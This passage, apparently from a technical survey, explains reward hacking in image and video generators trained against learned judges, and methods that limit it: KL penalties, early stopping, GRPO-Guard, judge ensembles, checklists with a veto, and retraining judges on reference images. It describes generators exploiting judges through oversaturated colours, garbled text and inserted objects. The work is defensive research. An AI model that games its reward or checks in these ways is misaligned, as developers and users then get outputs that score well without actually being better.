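Optimising pictures with either general judge made them worse than the originals. Personal taste explains only part of the new judge's advantage, since pictures optimised for somebody else also beat the originals. Optimising for the viewer's own taste added another 27 points, equivalent to winning about 54% of comparisons. When two people disagreed about a pair of pictures, the new judge correctly predicted the individual's choice 61% of the time for people in its training data and 55% for new people, compared with 50% for guessing.

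Maerten and colleagues also found that their judge steered pictures for younger viewers towards more saturated colours. Some of the saturation that looks like a judge's error may therefore reflect the raters' ages. 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, and Ma and colleagues say the result captures the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers".

Personal judges follow the preferences of the person looking at the picture, who may share common biases about other people. *Community Scorers* instead follow the preferences of the people shown. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers worked with organisations representing blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. Each community first assembled 400 photographs showing how it wanted to appear.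 A representative then rated about 300 generated pictures, and the researchers fine-tuned a VLM on those ratings.

On new pictures, the three scorers' rank correlations with the representatives' ratings were 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, compared with 0.14, 0.02 and 0.17 for HPSv2. As filters, the scorers let through between 20% and 50% of the badly rated pictures, whereas the same VLM without this training let through at least 95%. A general VLM prompted to rate how well a picture fits its text came closer to the scorers' performance, and the amount by which it fell short was not statistically significant.

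Each scorer learned from one person's ratings. The researchers justify this by saying that the representatives had spent considerable time building consensus in their communities, but it leaves no way to measure disagreement within a group. Such disagreement can matter. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of how people from different countries judge generated pictures of their own cultures, two Nigerian men saw nothing demeaning in a picture that the group's only woman found demeaning, so a majority vote would have labelled it acceptable.

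## Limiting how far the generator is optimised

Developers can reduce the damage from a reward model's errors without changing the reward model. They can penalise the generator for moving away from its original outputs, stop training early, or change how each update works. In published tests, these methods often lower the reward only slightly. But only a penalty measured from a fixed generator limits how far the generator can move however long it trains, and some reward hacking can still happen within that limit.

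### What a KL penalty aims for

For a single prompt, the penalised objective for a generator with output distribution $p$ is

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Its solution, which the derivation of Diffusion-DPO used without proof, is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the KL divergence as an average and combining the two terms gives

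$$J(p) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right] = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is zero only when $p = p^*$. The ideal generator under the penalty is therefore $p^*$, the original distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, compare two pictures under this optimum:

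$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\; e^{\,(r(x_1) - r(x_2))/\beta}$$

If one picture scores 2 points higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^2 \approx 7$ at $\beta = 1$ and by $e^4 \approx 55$ at $\beta = 0.5$. This factor depends only on $\beta$ and the difference in scores, so it is the same whether the 2 points come from a better picture or from an error in the reward model.

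The penalty therefore limits both real and false gains. Suppose again that a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each with a standard normal distribution. At $\beta = 1$, the ideal generator raises average quality and average error by 1 each. At $\beta = 0.5$, it raises them by 2 each.

A rare defect changes this balance. In the invented example where one picture in 1,000 has a defect that scores 6, training with $\beta = 1$ raised the defect's share to 13%. With $\beta = 2$, the share would be only 1.5%. Ordinary pictures would improve half as much, but average quality would fall only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.4, because there would be fewer defects.

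A picture that the original generator makes 1,000 times less often than another needs a score $6.9\beta$ points higher to become equally common after optimisation. This limits strange pictures that the judge overrates, but also good pictures that the original generator seldom made.

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score is the same as halving $\beta$. GRPO changes this scale when it divides by a group's standard deviation. The best and worst of the four fox pictures differed by 0.006 points, which would barely change their relative odds at $\beta = 1$. After normalisation the gap is 2.68, which would multiply those odds by about 15.

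### Measuring the distance from the original generator

Fan and colleagues can't compute this KL divergence exactly, so they penalise an upper bound, the sum of the divergences of the individual denoising steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_i) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ are the two generators' average predictions for the next picture, and $\sigma_i$ is the spread of the step. For a flow model, this amounts to a weighted squared difference between the predicted velocities.

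Passaro and colleagues object that the velocity penalty penalises a new route to the same pictures, while the developer cares about the pictures. They keep the penalty for stability and add a reward that depends on the whole group of pictures made from the same prompt. In one version, a picture loses reward for resembling the others in its group, as measured by DreamSim. On text rendering, this version reached an accuracy of 0.96 with 1% more training time than the velocity penalty alone, and its pictures were 17% more varied. Variety was also measured with DreamSim, so the 17% figure isn't a held-out test.

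### What the penalty costs

Fan and colleagues tested the penalty by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with one prompt, "A green colored rabbit". Without the penalty, the generator could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, both ImageReward and the separate aesthetic score were high.

Liu and colleagues ran a larger comparison with Flow-GRPO, tuning $\beta$ to keep the divergence small and nearly constant during training. The scores in the last two columns come from models that were not used as training rewards. The original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 4.07 on DeQA, which measures image quality, and 0.87 on ImageReward.

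| Training reward | Before training | KL penalty | After training | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| | | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| | | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| | | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The penalty reduced the gain in the training reward by at most 6%, but training took longer. With PickScore as the reward, the two held-out scores barely show a problem in the model trained without the penalty, but its outputs had converged on a single style, with nearly identical pictures from different starting noises. The penalty prevented this, though some prompts still led to reward hacking.

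Later results mostly agree. *dFlowGRPO* (2026), which trains flow models on discrete data, found that a penalty with $\beta = 0.01$ improved most of the other rewards when GenEval was the training reward. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) added an adaptive penalty to DiffusionNFT and got fewer blank white backgrounds while rewards stayed high. In *iADD* (2026), a penalty like Fan and colleagues' reduced reward hacking but performed worse than the paper's own method, which uses no penalty.

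*PRDP* provides less direct evidence. Its penalised method still followed the prompts in the test where DDPO collapsed, but the two algorithms differ in more than the penalty.

A penalty weight that works for one generator may not work for another. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) trained two generators with DRaFT. Stable Diffusion XL made high-quality pictures with a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each setting took a separate run of 32 GPU hours.

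### Penalising only the suspicious pictures

He and colleagues penalise only pictures whose scores look unreliable, to try to avoid slowing the real gains. They rank each batch with the training judge and with two others, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. A picture's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats according to the training judge, minus the average share it beats according to the other two. For example, a picture that beats 95% of the batch according to the training judge but an average of 45% according to the other two has an uncertainty of 0.50.

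They report that penalising about the most uncertain 10% was enough to prevent reward hacking. But the method depends on the judges disagreeing, so if all three overrate saturated colours, a neon picture gets a low uncertainty and is not penalised.

He and colleagues also replace the reference generator from time to time with a recent copy of the one in training. This stops the penalty from dominating once the generator has improved, but lets the generator drift further from the original.

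### Early stopping and checkpoint selection

A developer can also stop training before quality falls, or save copies of the generator (checkpoints) during training and choose one afterwards. Both need a held-out judge, because the training score usually keeps rising and the last checkpoint would score highest.

That judge doesn't have to find the peak exactly. In the saturation example, stopping one step before or after the peak lowers people's rating by only 5 points. The larger risk is that the held-out judge has the same blind spot and also chooses the neon pictures. Choosing the best of many checkpoints is also a mild form of best-of-$n$ selection, so the judge that picked the winning checkpoint will tend to score it too high. A different judge, preferably a group of people, should do the final evaluation.

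*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that DDPO and AlignProp rely on someone inspecting the images to decide when to stop training, which is hard to do at scale. Stopping early also gives up any real improvement from further training.

A KL penalty can keep some of that improvement. Liu and colleagues found that the penalised generator eventually reached the same high reward as the unpenalised one without the loss of image quality, so the penalty was not equivalent to early stopping. The penalty changes the path that training takes, whereas early stopping can only choose a point along the unpenalised run.

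### Different rewards for different denoising steps

Zhang and colleagues argue that giving every denoising step the same reward encourages overfitting to the judge. Their method, TDPO, trains a critic, as Liang and colleagues' later method does, and gives each step the reward

$$r(x_N, c) - \hat r_\phi(x_i, c)$$

where $\hat r_\phi$ is the critic's prediction from the half-finished picture $x_i$. A step gets a positive reward if the finished picture scores better than the critic expected. The generator and critic are both updated after each denoising step.

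A second version, TDPO-R, addresses primacy bias, a reinforcement learning network's tendency to overfit its earliest experiences. Zhang and colleagues divided the critic's neurons into active ones and dormant ones, which output nothing. Earlier reinforcement learning research had suggested resetting the dormant neurons to restore a network's ability to learn. In this case, resetting either the dormant neurons or all the neurons made over-optimisation worse, while resetting only the active ones reduced it. TDPO-R therefore gives the active neurons new random weights at regular intervals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that dormant neurons restrain overfitting, but the experiment doesn't show how.

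The method was tested by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three rewards and plotting another judge's score against the training score for each. At the same training score, both versions of the method scored higher with the other judge than DDPO and AlignProp did, and resetting the active neurons helped more than a KL penalty. These comparisons use only learned judges. In one, the training reward was PickScore and the test judge was HPSv2, and both are CLIP models.

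*Explore or Converge?* contradicts part of this result in a comparison at matched aesthetic scores, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. FID here appears to measure distance from the original generator's pictures, so lower values mean less change.

| Method | Aesthetic score | FID | ImageReward | Variety (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.51 | | 0.916 | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 95.2 | 0.897 | 0.601 |
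| DPOK, with a KL penalty | 5.96 | 63.3 | 0.793 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 101.4 | 0.676 | 0.517 |
| Stage-guided optimisation | 5.97 | 49.4 | 0.998 | 0.653 |

TDPO came last on all three held-out measures. The comparison doesn't list TDPO-R, whose resets might have improved the result. The two papers also used different generators and prompts, so it's hard to say how well TDPO's advantage carries over. DPOK stayed closer to the original generator than DDPO and kept more variety, but had a lower ImageReward score.

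The last row is the paper's own method, which divides denoising into three stages. It finds the boundaries from the amount of noise left and from how much the CLIP score of the predicted clean picture changes between steps. Early steps, when the picture is mostly noise, earn a reward for moving away from the starting noise. Middle steps earn the judge's score plus a term that encourages exploration when it improves the match with the prompt. Late steps, which can do little except exaggerate details, earn

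$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\hat x_i - x^{\text{pre}}\big\|^2$$

where $\hat x_i$ is the predicted clean picture and $x^{\text{pre}}$ is the original generator's picture for the same prompt. This pulls the late steps back towards the original, much as a KL penalty does.

In a test with PickScore as the reward, adding the late-stage term to the other two raised the CLIP score from 0.241 to 0.244. The CLIP score isn't an independent check, because the method uses CLIP to set the stages, but people in a user study preferred the method's pictures to those from Flow-GRPO and DDPO. The full method also cut the time to reach a given PickScore from 10.4 hours to 6.6.

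### Repairing the clipping in GRPO

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang and colleagues trace over-optimisation to a fault in GRPO's clipping. Suppose an update has shifted the mean of a step by $\delta$, the step has spread $s$, and the sampler drew noise $z$. The logarithm of the probability ratio is then

$$\ln \rho = \frac{\delta \cdot z}{s} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2s^2}$$

The first term averages zero and the second is always negative, so the typical ratio falls below 1 as soon as the generator changes. Steps from high-scoring pictures then rarely reach the upper limit of $1 + \varepsilon$. Wang and colleagues found none that exceeded it, so clipping never limited those updates, but many ratios fell below the lower limit at the last denoising step.

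GRPO-Guard removes the negative term and multiplies the rest by $s$, which leaves $\delta \cdot z$. This centres the ratios on 1 and makes their spread more even across steps. The method also reweights the steps, which reduces the largest gradients from about 20 times the smallest to about 2.5 times.

The table adds GRPO-Guard and a second generator to the gold scores reported earlier. The original generator has a gold score of 1. The two runs in each pair reached nearly the same training reward.

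| Generator | Training reward | Gold score, ordinary GRPO | Gold score, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| | Text accuracy | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| | PickScore | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| | Text accuracy | 0.96 | 1.02 |

People who compared 100 pairs of pictures per task also clearly preferred the image quality of GRPO-Guard's pictures. The GRPO-Guard runs used lower learning rates than the ordinary ones, which may account for some of the difference. With GenEval as the reward, Stable Diffusion still ended well below its original gold score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't remove hacking caused by the reward model itself.

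In a supplementary test on text rendering, Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 slowed ordinary Flow-GRPO substantially. GRPO-Guard learned faster, and combining it with the penalty gave a better result than the penalty alone.

### Correcting the generator with real pictures first

Some of what preference training adds, such as well-formed faces, was already in the photographs the generator learned from. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) argue that preference training has to use a single imperfect score both to repair defects such as malformed faces and to teach people's tastes. Light training leaves objects malformed, but heavy training makes pictures too bright.

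They separate the two jobs. First they train a discriminator, a classifier that tells real pictures from generated ones, using features from DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images. If $D(x)$ is its probability that picture $x$ is real, the reward is

$$\ln\frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} \approx \ln\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

where $q$ is the distribution of real pictures. Putting this reward into the KL-penalised optimum with $\beta = 1$ gives $p_{\text{ref}} \times q/p_{\text{ref}} = q$. The ideal result is therefore the real distribution, or at least one that matches it in the features the discriminator can use. Only then do they train on preferences, with the KL penalty measured from the corrected generator.

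Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested the correction on four generators that make pictures from categories such as "spider" or "bus" instead of text prompts. They trained each on ImageReward at three strengths, with and without the correction, and scored the results with HPSv2, which was not used in training. They also tracked brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness. For a similar change in any of these five statistics, the corrected generators had higher HPSv2 scores. In the samples, strong preference training made the uncorrected generators' pictures noticeably brighter and whiter, while the corrected generators' pictures kept natural colours.

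The discriminator can be over-optimised as well. Values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.2 brought the generated images closest to the real ones, but at 0.05 the generator reproduced less of the real images' variety, and at 0.025 it collapsed. A discriminator trained from scratch worked poorly as a reward despite 95% accuracy on held-out images, perhaps because it had learned to detect artefacts that hardly affect how an image looks.

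### Which limits survive longer training

The limits differ most in what would happen if training never stopped. Without a penalty, the generator that maximises the expected score makes only the highest-scoring pictures it can. Training with TDPO-R or GRPO-Guard still maximises the score, so these methods can delay or avoid some exploitation but set no final limit. Clipping restricts the size of each update, but a thousand small updates can still change the generator greatly. Smoothing the reward gradients doesn't prevent this either when an error covers a wide range of pictures. Early stopping prevents further damage only if the held-out judge detects the problem in time.

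A KL penalty with a fixed reference is different because its optimum stays the same during training. In the example with the rare defect, an ideal generator trained with $\beta = 1$ stays at 13% defects however long training lasts. The penalty therefore limits exploitation, but 13% may still be too many defects for a product. The penalty also does nothing about errors that are common in the original generator's pictures. Fixing those requires changing the judge.

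Replacing the reference removes the limit. If training reaches the optimum and the developer then makes that generator the new reference, the next optimum is

$$p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta} \times e^{r/\beta} = p_{\text{ref}}\, e^{2r/\beta}$$

up to a constant, the same as halving $\beta$. One replacement would take the defects from 13% to 75%. He and colleagues' selective penalty changes this calculation, but their moving reference still needs the other judges to catch what the training judge misses.

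Stage-guided optimisation has a fixed anchor only in its late steps, so its middle steps can still change the layout in ways that raise the judge's score. Correcting the generator with real pictures gives the penalty a better reference, so a developer can choose a larger $\beta$ without keeping as many of the original defects, but it adds no new limit on preference training.

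## Making the reward model harder to exploit

Limiting how much a generator changes does not fix the reward model's errors. Developers can also change the reward, by combining several reward models, removing the reward for known tricks, or retraining the reward model as the generator changes. These methods have produced better images in published tests, but each depends on something the developer may not have, such as reward models with different errors, a list of the tricks, good reference images or new human labels.

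### When averaging judges helps

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a picture with a rare defect has a true value of −3, but a judge scores it 6. If three other judges score it correctly, the average of the four scores is −0.75 and the picture no longer wins, but if all four make the same mistake, the average is still 6.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the general case for language-model judges. If each of $J$ judges has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the error of their average score has variance

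$$\rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{J}$$

Adding judges shrinks the second part but leaves the first unchanged. At a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2 independent ones. The table applies the formula to the earlier defect-free example, where a judge picks the best of 16 pictures and a perfect judge would reach a quality of 1.77.

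| Judges | Correlation of errors | Variance of the average error | True quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.44 |

Four independent judges do better than any number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

A developer can't use the judges' scores alone to measure the errors they share. If every judge gives saturated pictures an extra point, the scores are the same whether the pictures are a point better or all the judges are wrong by a point. Disagreement reveals only the errors that judges don't share, which also limits He and colleagues' penalty on disputed pictures. Finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact measurement. Afrin and Shihab also show that random noise in this evidence looks just like a shared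 error. They suggest using two outside measures of different kinds, whose noise is unlikely to coincide.

Experiments with language models gave similar results. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the members made some of the same mistakes. Groups worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single one, but late in training the reward still rose while the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding unbiased judges brings the result closer to the best achievable one. If the judges share a bias, adding more brings the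 result closer to what that bias favours.

For images, Ban and colleagues tested a training recipe published with DiffusionNFT that adds together the scores from PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP. After this training, FLUX.2-dev won only 29% of comparisons with its original version, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The three reward models may share errors because they are all CLIP models, but two of the recipe's five stages also added programmed rewards for objects or text, which may also have contributed to the result.

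### Rewards that check different things

Reward models can also complement each other by measuring different things. Hong and colleagues point out that most rewards cover only one aspect of an image, which leaves the others open to exploitation. Their ArtifactReward helped because it detected distortions that the other rewards missed.

When Liang and colleagues added HPS to GenEval, the generator produced fuller scenes instead of the empty backgrounds that often resulted from training on GenEval alone. Combining the rewards reduced and delayed reward hacking, but the generator could still come to rely on shortcuts with enough training, so they also recommend early stopping. They found that a KL penalty mainly slowed training, since pictures from runs with and without it showed similar hacking at comparable rewards. Liu and colleagues, however, had found that a penalty gave better pictures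 at nearly equal reward, so its benefit seems to depend on the training method or the penalty's weight.

A generator trained on several rewards at once has to satisfy all of them, so it can score lower on each than if it were trained on that reward alone. With CLIP, HPS and GenEval together, Liang and colleagues' method brought Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 0.92 on GenEval and 0.313 on HPS, compared with 0.98 and 0.364 when it trained on each alone. In a test by Mao and colleagues, training on PickScore and text accuracy together raised text accuracy to 0.91 but left PickScore at 21.60, slightly below the original generator's 21.70. Rewards also have different scales, so Liang and colleagues gave their reward-predicting critic a separate output for each one, which raised GenEval from 0.42 to 0.50 on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

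*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o4-mini, a general VLM, to write ten yes/no criteria for each prompt, rather than combining existing scores. The same model checks each picture against the criteria, and the reward is the fraction it meets. Training on this reward raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.90, while training on HPSv2 lowered it to 0.80. Human annotators checked 1,000 criteria and found 98.1% consistent with their prompts. They agreed with 94.8% of o4-mini's verdicts.

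o4-mini is weaker at counting than that average suggests. It sometimes miscounted overlapping zebras or intertwined bicycles, especially in poor-quality images. Training raised the counting score of a 3.8-billion-parameter generator from 46% to 61%, but a much weaker generator stayed at about 25%. A weak generator produces more of the muddled images that o4-mini misjudges, so the reward is least reliable for the generators that most need to improve.

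*Getting Space Right* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of error by giving the judge measuring tools. To check whether a palm tree is closer to the camera than a blue umbrella, the judge can call one program to locate the objects and another to estimate their depth. These programs can supply information that the VLM may miss when it looks at the picture, and that a second VLM might also miss. Training with this judge, on prompts that went from simple to complex, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's average score on spatial tests from 78.4 to 83.9. Generators trained instead on the fixed rules of existing benchmarks improved on those benchmarks but eventually scored below the original generator on others.

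### Five million votes and two checklists

The most complete attempt to combine rewards comes from Ban and colleagues at Arena, the company that runs the LMArena leaderboard. They started with about five million votes that visitors cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. From these they trained a preference judge based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open VLM, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They slightly changed the colours of the training pictures and added faint noise so that the judge would depend less on such details.

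Even with so many votes, the judge was not safe to use alone. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on its score, the best checkpoint won 50.7% of comparisons with the original model, and the images increasingly omitted things specified in the prompts. They attribute this to the use of a single score. If making an image prettier is easier than including every object in the prompt, the generator can gain more points for beauty than it loses for omitting an object.

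They therefore added a faithfulness checklist, with an average of 18 questions per prompt arranged in a tree. If the answer to "Is there a mandala in the image?" is no, the program also marks "Is the mandala symmetrical?" as no without asking it. On its own, this reward produced washed-out pictures that won 36.6% of comparisons. Combined with the preference score, it won 58.9%, but the generator began to add objects that made the requested ideas easier to recognise. For a prompt in which toys were to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

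A second checklist penalises such additions. One of its items, for example, is that the picture contains no prominent objects the prompt didn't request. But an extra tree or passer-by is not a mistake when the prompt leaves room for invention. When Ban and colleagues applied this checklist to every prompt, some backgrounds turned flat white. So they had a language model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and counted the second checklist only for the strict ones, about 31% of prompts. This is called gating. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

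### Normalisation and the veto

The three rewards have different scales, so the program normalises each one before adding them. It subtracts the batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives a preference score $z_{\text{pref}}$, a faithfulness score $z_{\text{faith}}$ and a constraint score $z_{\text{constr}}$. With $g = 1$ for strict prompts and 0 for others, the combined reward is

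$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\, z_{\text{constr}}$$

The bar over the preference score marks a possible veto. In 205 failures of a generator trained without one, Ban and colleagues found two recurring tricks, the garbled text and the drift towards photorealism described earlier. They wrote a detector question for each. The one for photorealism applies only to prompts that ask for a non-photographic style. If a detector finds its trick, $v = 1$, and otherwise $v = 0$. The preference score then becomes

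$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},\, 0)$$

Suppose a strict prompt is for a fox reading a newspaper, and one picture is very attractive but has a garbled headline. Its preference score is 1.5, its faithfulness score 0.4 and its constraint score 0.2, so its total reward would be 2.1 without the veto. The detector detects the garbled headline, so the veto reduces the preference score to $1.5 - 1 \times 1.5 = 0$ and the total reward to 0.6. A plainer picture with clean text and scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 gets a higher reward of 1.4.

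The veto can only cancel a positive preference score. If the garbled picture had started with a score of −0.5, the veto would have left it unchanged.

A simpler design would add a point to every picture that passes the detector, giving the plain fox a reward of 2.4 and the garbled one 2.1. But a garbled picture with a preference score of 2.0 would get 2.6 and win again. The veto would reduce its reward to 0.6, whatever its preference score. The extra point would also reward dull pictures just for containing no garbled text.

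The veto only partly removes the generator's incentive to get text past the detector, although Ban and colleagues argue that it removes it entirely. A garbled headline that the detector misses earns 2.1 instead of 0.6, so training still favours text that gets past it.

### What the composed reward achieved

Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with DiffusionNFT's loss, once with rewards from their own preference judge and once with rewards from PickScore. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original on 1,000 prompts. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had no part in the training reward, picked the winners.

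| Training reward | With the Arena judge | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| With constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| With constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| With gated constraints and detectors, as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| With gated constraints and detectors, as a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
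| Average of the generators with and without the veto | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Using the detectors as a veto beat adding their scores to the reward by 11 points with the Arena judge and 15 with PickScore, and GPT-5.4 also favoured the veto when judging the same pictures. However, including the detectors did not by itself raise the win rate, which was slightly lower with the veto than without it, by less than the margin of error.

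The detectors did change which comparisons the generator won. Clean text accounted for 9% of the wins with the veto and 3% without it, while the version without the veto won more often on composition. The two versions also often failed on different prompts. One clearly lost 204 comparisons and the other 234, with only 92 prompts in common. Ban and colleagues averaged the weight changes of the two generators, and the result beat both. Averaging two saved versions from a single run helped less, which suggests that the difference between the rewards mattered.

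Ban and colleagues repeated the experiment on Ideogram 4, the highest-ranked open generator at the time. When trained on the Arena judge's preference score, the generator won 26.6% of comparisons with the original. Adding the faithfulness checklist raised this to 40.1%, and adding the gated constraints as well raised it to 55.3%. All three runs also rewarded accurate text, because training without this reward had damaged the generator's lettering. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the version with the checklist but not the constraints won 57.9%, so the two test judges disagree about whether it was better than the original. Both rated the version with neither addition far worse than the original, and the version with both additions better. The team did not use a veto because this last version's pictures showed no clear tricks.

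Training the preference judge on more votes also raised win rates. With about 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 votes, the same combination of rewards gave FLUX.2-dev win rates of 53.7%, 60.7% and 61.1%, and the full set gave 64.2%. Over 500 times as much data therefore raised the win rate by about ten points, which fits the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found with language models. All four runs included the checklists, so they don't show whether more votes would make a preference score safer to use by itself.

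The best evidence comes from blind human votes on the live leaderboard, where FLUX.2-dev's rating rose by 69 points, from 1133 to 1202, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram 4's rating rose from 1204 to 1224, but the new rating has a margin of error of 13 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. These votes come from the same website as the votes that trained the Arena judge, so the ratings can't reveal a bias that the site's visitors share.

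Ban and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might change the order of the closer results. They also used the test prompts to choose the best of five saved checkpoints, which inflates every result in the table. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the averaged generator still had a win rate of 60.1%, compared with only 46.7% for the version with an added detector reward.

The rewards are also less independent than they look, because Qwen3.6-27B answers both checklists and the detector questions, and the Arena judge is a version of the same model. If Qwen fails to recognise a malformed hand, all four parts of the reward may miss it.

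### Retraining the judge on reference images

A fixed list of questions can't cover tricks that appear later in training. Mao and colleagues instead update the judge along with the generator, in a method called Adv-GRPO. They first had Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, make eight reference pictures for each prompt. During training, the program compares the judge's average score for new pictures with its average for the references. If the new pictures score higher, Mao and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain the judge to tell the two groups apart, with the loss

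$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln R(x_{\text{ref}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\big(1 - R(x_{\text{gen}})\big)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the judge's output, between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the references score higher and the generator's pictures score lower. If the generator has been getting high scores with neon colours and the references have natural ones, the judge can learn to give neon lower scores. With PickScore as the judge, Mao and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of its image network.

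On Stable Diffusion 3, Flow-GRPO and Adv-GRPO reached nearly the same average PickScore (22.82 and 22.78), so any difference in their pictures was not due to a lower score. Twelve expert raters compared pictures for 100 prompts in each setting. They preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality to Flow-GRPO's 70% of the time.

Adv-GRPO repaired only part of the damage that Flow-GRPO had done to image quality with either reward. With PickScore, it beat the original generator on aesthetics 72.6% of the time. Text accuracy is a programmed check that cannot be retrained, so Mao and colleagues added a reward for CLIP similarity to the reference pictures. That version beat Flow-GRPO on aesthetics 85.3% of the time but remained slightly below the original generator.

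They got better results by replacing the preference judge. They put a small classifier on top of DINOv2, the network that Beltran-Velez and colleagues also used, and trained it to distinguish reference pictures from generated ones. It scores both the whole picture and random patches, which makes local flaws harder to hide. The resulting generator beat the original on aesthetics, image quality and fit to the prompt, with a 72.4% win rate on aesthetics. Its GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69. As few as 200 reference pictures gave about the same similarity to the references as 1,000.

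This reward trains the generator to match the style of the reference images instead of raters' preferences. If Qwen-Image draws hands badly or makes every face young, the classifier has no basis for penalising those flaws. It may also penalise a better picture for not looking like Qwen-Image's. A developer who already has the best generator available has no stronger one to copy.

Mao and colleagues' warning sign has a weakness too, since it may lead to retraining when no hacking has occurred. They report that new pictures scored above the references throughout training. Either the generator was exploiting the reward model the whole time, or the reward model underrated Qwen-Image's style from the start. Their finding that existing reward models give low scores to many good reference pictures supports the second explanation.

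### Learning quality as well as realness

A judge that only separates real examples from generated ones may not learn what makes an example good. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that it may rely on faint traces of the generator that no viewer would notice. The generator then learns to remove those traces, so the judge classifies its videos as real even though they are no better.

The experiments use a small video generator and a reward model that scores half-finished videos in the generator's compressed internal form. This saves computation but makes the reward model very easy to exploit. When the reward model was fixed and there was no other restraint, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and had collapsed by update 100. Continued training on real videos slowed the damage, but over 1,000 updates the reward still rose from 0.64 to 0.74 while a measure of motion fell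 from 68 to 28.

Updating the judge did not prevent collapse either. In one run, the motion score fell from 84 at update 350 to 17 at update 450, even though the judge was being trained on the generator's newest videos throughout. A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse.

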